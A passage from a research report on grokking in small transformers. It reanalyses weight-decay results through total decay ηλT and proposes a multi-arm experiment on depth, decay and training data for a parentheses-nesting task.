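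Another series changed one property of the task at a time. Each digit stood for a number according to a code, and the first and second digits could use different codes. Ootani varied how many swaps separated the two codes while keeping every symbol equally common. All the models generalised when the codes matched. The table gives the number out of 12 that generalised when they did not, along with the results for different strengths of weight decay on ordinary addition:

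| Condition | 12K weights | 1M weights | 50M weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes four swaps apart | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Codes eight swaps apart | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| λ = 0.01 | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| λ = 0.1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| λ = 0.3 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Larger models did worse on mismatched codes. To check whether they were just slower to learn, Ootani trained the largest ones for three times as long on codes four swaps apart, but only one of 12 generalised. Lower learning rates did not help either. However, the three sizes differed in width as well as depth (2, 4 and 12 layers), so the experiment doesn't show whether depth caused the difference.

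Ootani fixed the predictions and the criteria for judging them before running any comparisons between sizes. The prediction for weight decay failed. Ootani's earlier study, *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, had found an inverted U, with the most success at moderate decay. The later study did not find one at any size, and Ootani concludes that the inverted U came from the earlier study's training procedure, which started from a pretrained model.

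There is a simpler possibility. The fall in the earlier study was at λ = 1, and the later one stopped at λ = 0.3. The runs also differed about tenfold in length. Assuming five steps per epoch, the results for the smallest model are:

| Study | λ | Shrinkage per step | ηλT | Share that generalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.01 | 0.003% | about 0.2 | 27% |
| Earlier | 0.1 | 0.03% | about 2 | 90% |
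| Earlier | 1 | 0.3% | about 20 | 0% |
| Later | 0.01 | 0.003% | about 2 | 83% |
| Later | 0.1 | 0.03% | about 23 | 100% |
| Later | 0.3 | 0.09% | about 68 | 100% |

The two settings with a total decay of about 2 gave similar results, although λ differed tenfold. At a total of about 20, one setting always succeeded, while the other, which shrank the weights ten times as fast, always failed. This suggests that too little total decay and too much decay per step are separate causes of failure. Testing λ = 1 in the later study would show whether the inverted U had really disappeared.

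Run length may also explain why only one of the largest models generalised at λ = 0.01. When the codes matched and λ was 0.1, the median small, medium and large models generalised after 700, 900 and 2,300 epochs, or at an ηλT of about 1.1, 1.4 and 3.5. At λ = 0.01, a full run of 15,000 epochs reaches an ηλT of only about 2.3, which is enough for a typical small or medium model but not for a typical large one. Ootani also suggests that these runs may have ended too early. If so, many of the largest models should generalise by about 23,000 epochs.

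Researchers could build a parentheses task on the same principle. There are 5,460 strings of even length from 2 to 12, of which 196 are well nested, 4,186 have unequal counts, and 1,078 have equal counts but are not well nested (the OOD strings). Researchers could test a network on all of them every time. But the network could quite easily memorise the 196 well-nested strings, so the short task would complement the original one, not replace it.

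### A proposed experiment

The following design is this report's own proposal. It uses the original parentheses task, with strings of up to 40 symbols, and decoupled weight decay.

The core experiment compares one, two and three layers at weight decay λ = 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. With learning rate η = 0.0001 and T = 100,000 steps, ηλT is 0, 0.1, 1 and 10 at every depth. The strongest decay shrinks the weights by only 0.01% per step. Each of the 12 combinations has 40 networks, each with its own initial weights, data order and sample of strings. With 100 strings per step, the 480 networks would take about 440 GPU hours, judging by the 25 hours that Li and colleagues report for their much shorter runs.

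Before training, the researchers would fix the criteria for classifying the networks. One reasonable choice is to classify a network as Nested if it rejects at least 90% of the OOD strings, Equal-Count if it rejects at most 10%, and First-Symbol if at least 95% of its answers match that rule. The rest would count as unclassified, and networks still changing at the end of training would count as censored.

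Six further arms, each with 40 networks per setting, would separate the causes:

1. **Equal size.** One-layer and three-layer networks have the same number of weights as the two-layer ones, using the feed-forward widths given earlier.
2. **Shared layers.** Networks apply a single layer two or three times.
3. **Timed decay.** Decay operates only until a network reaches 99% ID accuracy, or only after that point. Tying the switch to accuracy allows for differences in how fast networks learn.
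4. **Norm clipping.** Networks train without decay, but after each step the researchers rescale all the weights to the norm that a matching network with decay had at that step. A second group gets one such rescaling, halfway through training.
5. **Known solutions.** Networks start with weights that already compute Nested or Equal-Count, then train on the usual ambiguous strings.
6. **Altered data.** Networks train on more almost-nested strings, more almost-equal strings, or a control mix that changes just as many strings without favouring either rule.

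Comparing the two norm-clipping groups would help show whether small weights are enough or whether the gradual loss of unused circuits also matters. Weight decay is off in both groups, unlike in Verma's clipping experiment.

The fifth arm separates the rules a network can represent from those that training finds. Researchers would first produce the starting weights by training networks on data that include the OOD strings, labelled by the chosen rule. If a one-layer network can't learn Nested from these data, the rule is probably too hard for it to represent or learn. If it learns Nested and keeps it when trained on the ambiguous strings, but networks with random initial weights never reach it, the obstacle is finding the rule.

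*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* reports an earlier experiment of this kind, which further trained small recurrent networks that already predicted well-nested parentheses almost perfectly. Their test loss rose from 0.8% above the theoretical minimum to 1.0% above it without a penalty on the weights, and to 4.4% above it with an L2 penalty. Training therefore moved the networks away from a nearly perfect solution in both cases. The experiment used one seed and one strong penalty, so it doesn't show what weaker decay would do.

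A single starting point could also be unusual. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* examined the loss around a hand-built network, and notes that such a search can't be exhaustive and that better solutions may lie elsewhere. Each of the 40 networks should therefore start from a separately trained solution.

The table gives what each view predicts in its strongest form:

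| Arm | Weight decay decides | Depth decides | Training data decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth and decay at matched ηλT | The mix of rules changes with ηλT, towards the rule with the smaller norm at each depth | Depths differ at every ηλT, including zero | The mix of rules is similar in all 12 combinations |
| Equal size | The result follows the norm of each rule in the resized network | Differences between depths remain | Little changes |
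| Shared layers | With decay, Nested becomes more common if sharing lowers its norm | A layer applied twice behaves like two layers | Little changes |
| Timed decay | Late decay can still change the rule | Timing affects speed but not the final rule | Timing makes little difference |
| Norm clipping | Repeated clipping has the same effect as decay | Clipping doesn't change which depths learn Nested | Clipping makes little difference |
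| Known solutions | With enough decay, both starting points lead to the rule with the smaller norm | One-layer networks fail to learn or keep Nested; deeper ones can keep it | Both starting points lead to the rule the data favour |
| Altered data | Strong decay cancels the effect of the mix unless the mix changes the norms | No mix leads one-layer networks to Nested | The mix shifts the rule at every depth |

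To test the weight decay predictions, researchers need to know which rule has the smaller norm before they see the outcome. They could use the networks trained for the fifth arm to make the comparison of norms suggested earlier.

The causes may also interact. If training on almost-equal strings leads two-layer networks to learn Nested, but one-layer networks never learn it, then depth would limit which rules are available and the data would influence the choice among them. No single arm could show this, so the experiment has to train networks on the altered mixes at all three depths, with and without weight decay.

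Detecting an interaction takes more runs than a simple comparison. Suppose decay raises the share of Nested networks by 30 percentage points more at two layers than at three. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 80 networks in each of the four groups, twice as many as the proposal has. With 40 per group, the smallest difference the design could reliably detect is about 42 points. That would be enough to detect a reversal like the one Li and colleagues reported if, for example, decay raised the share by 30 points at two layers and lowered it by 30 at three, a difference of 60 points.
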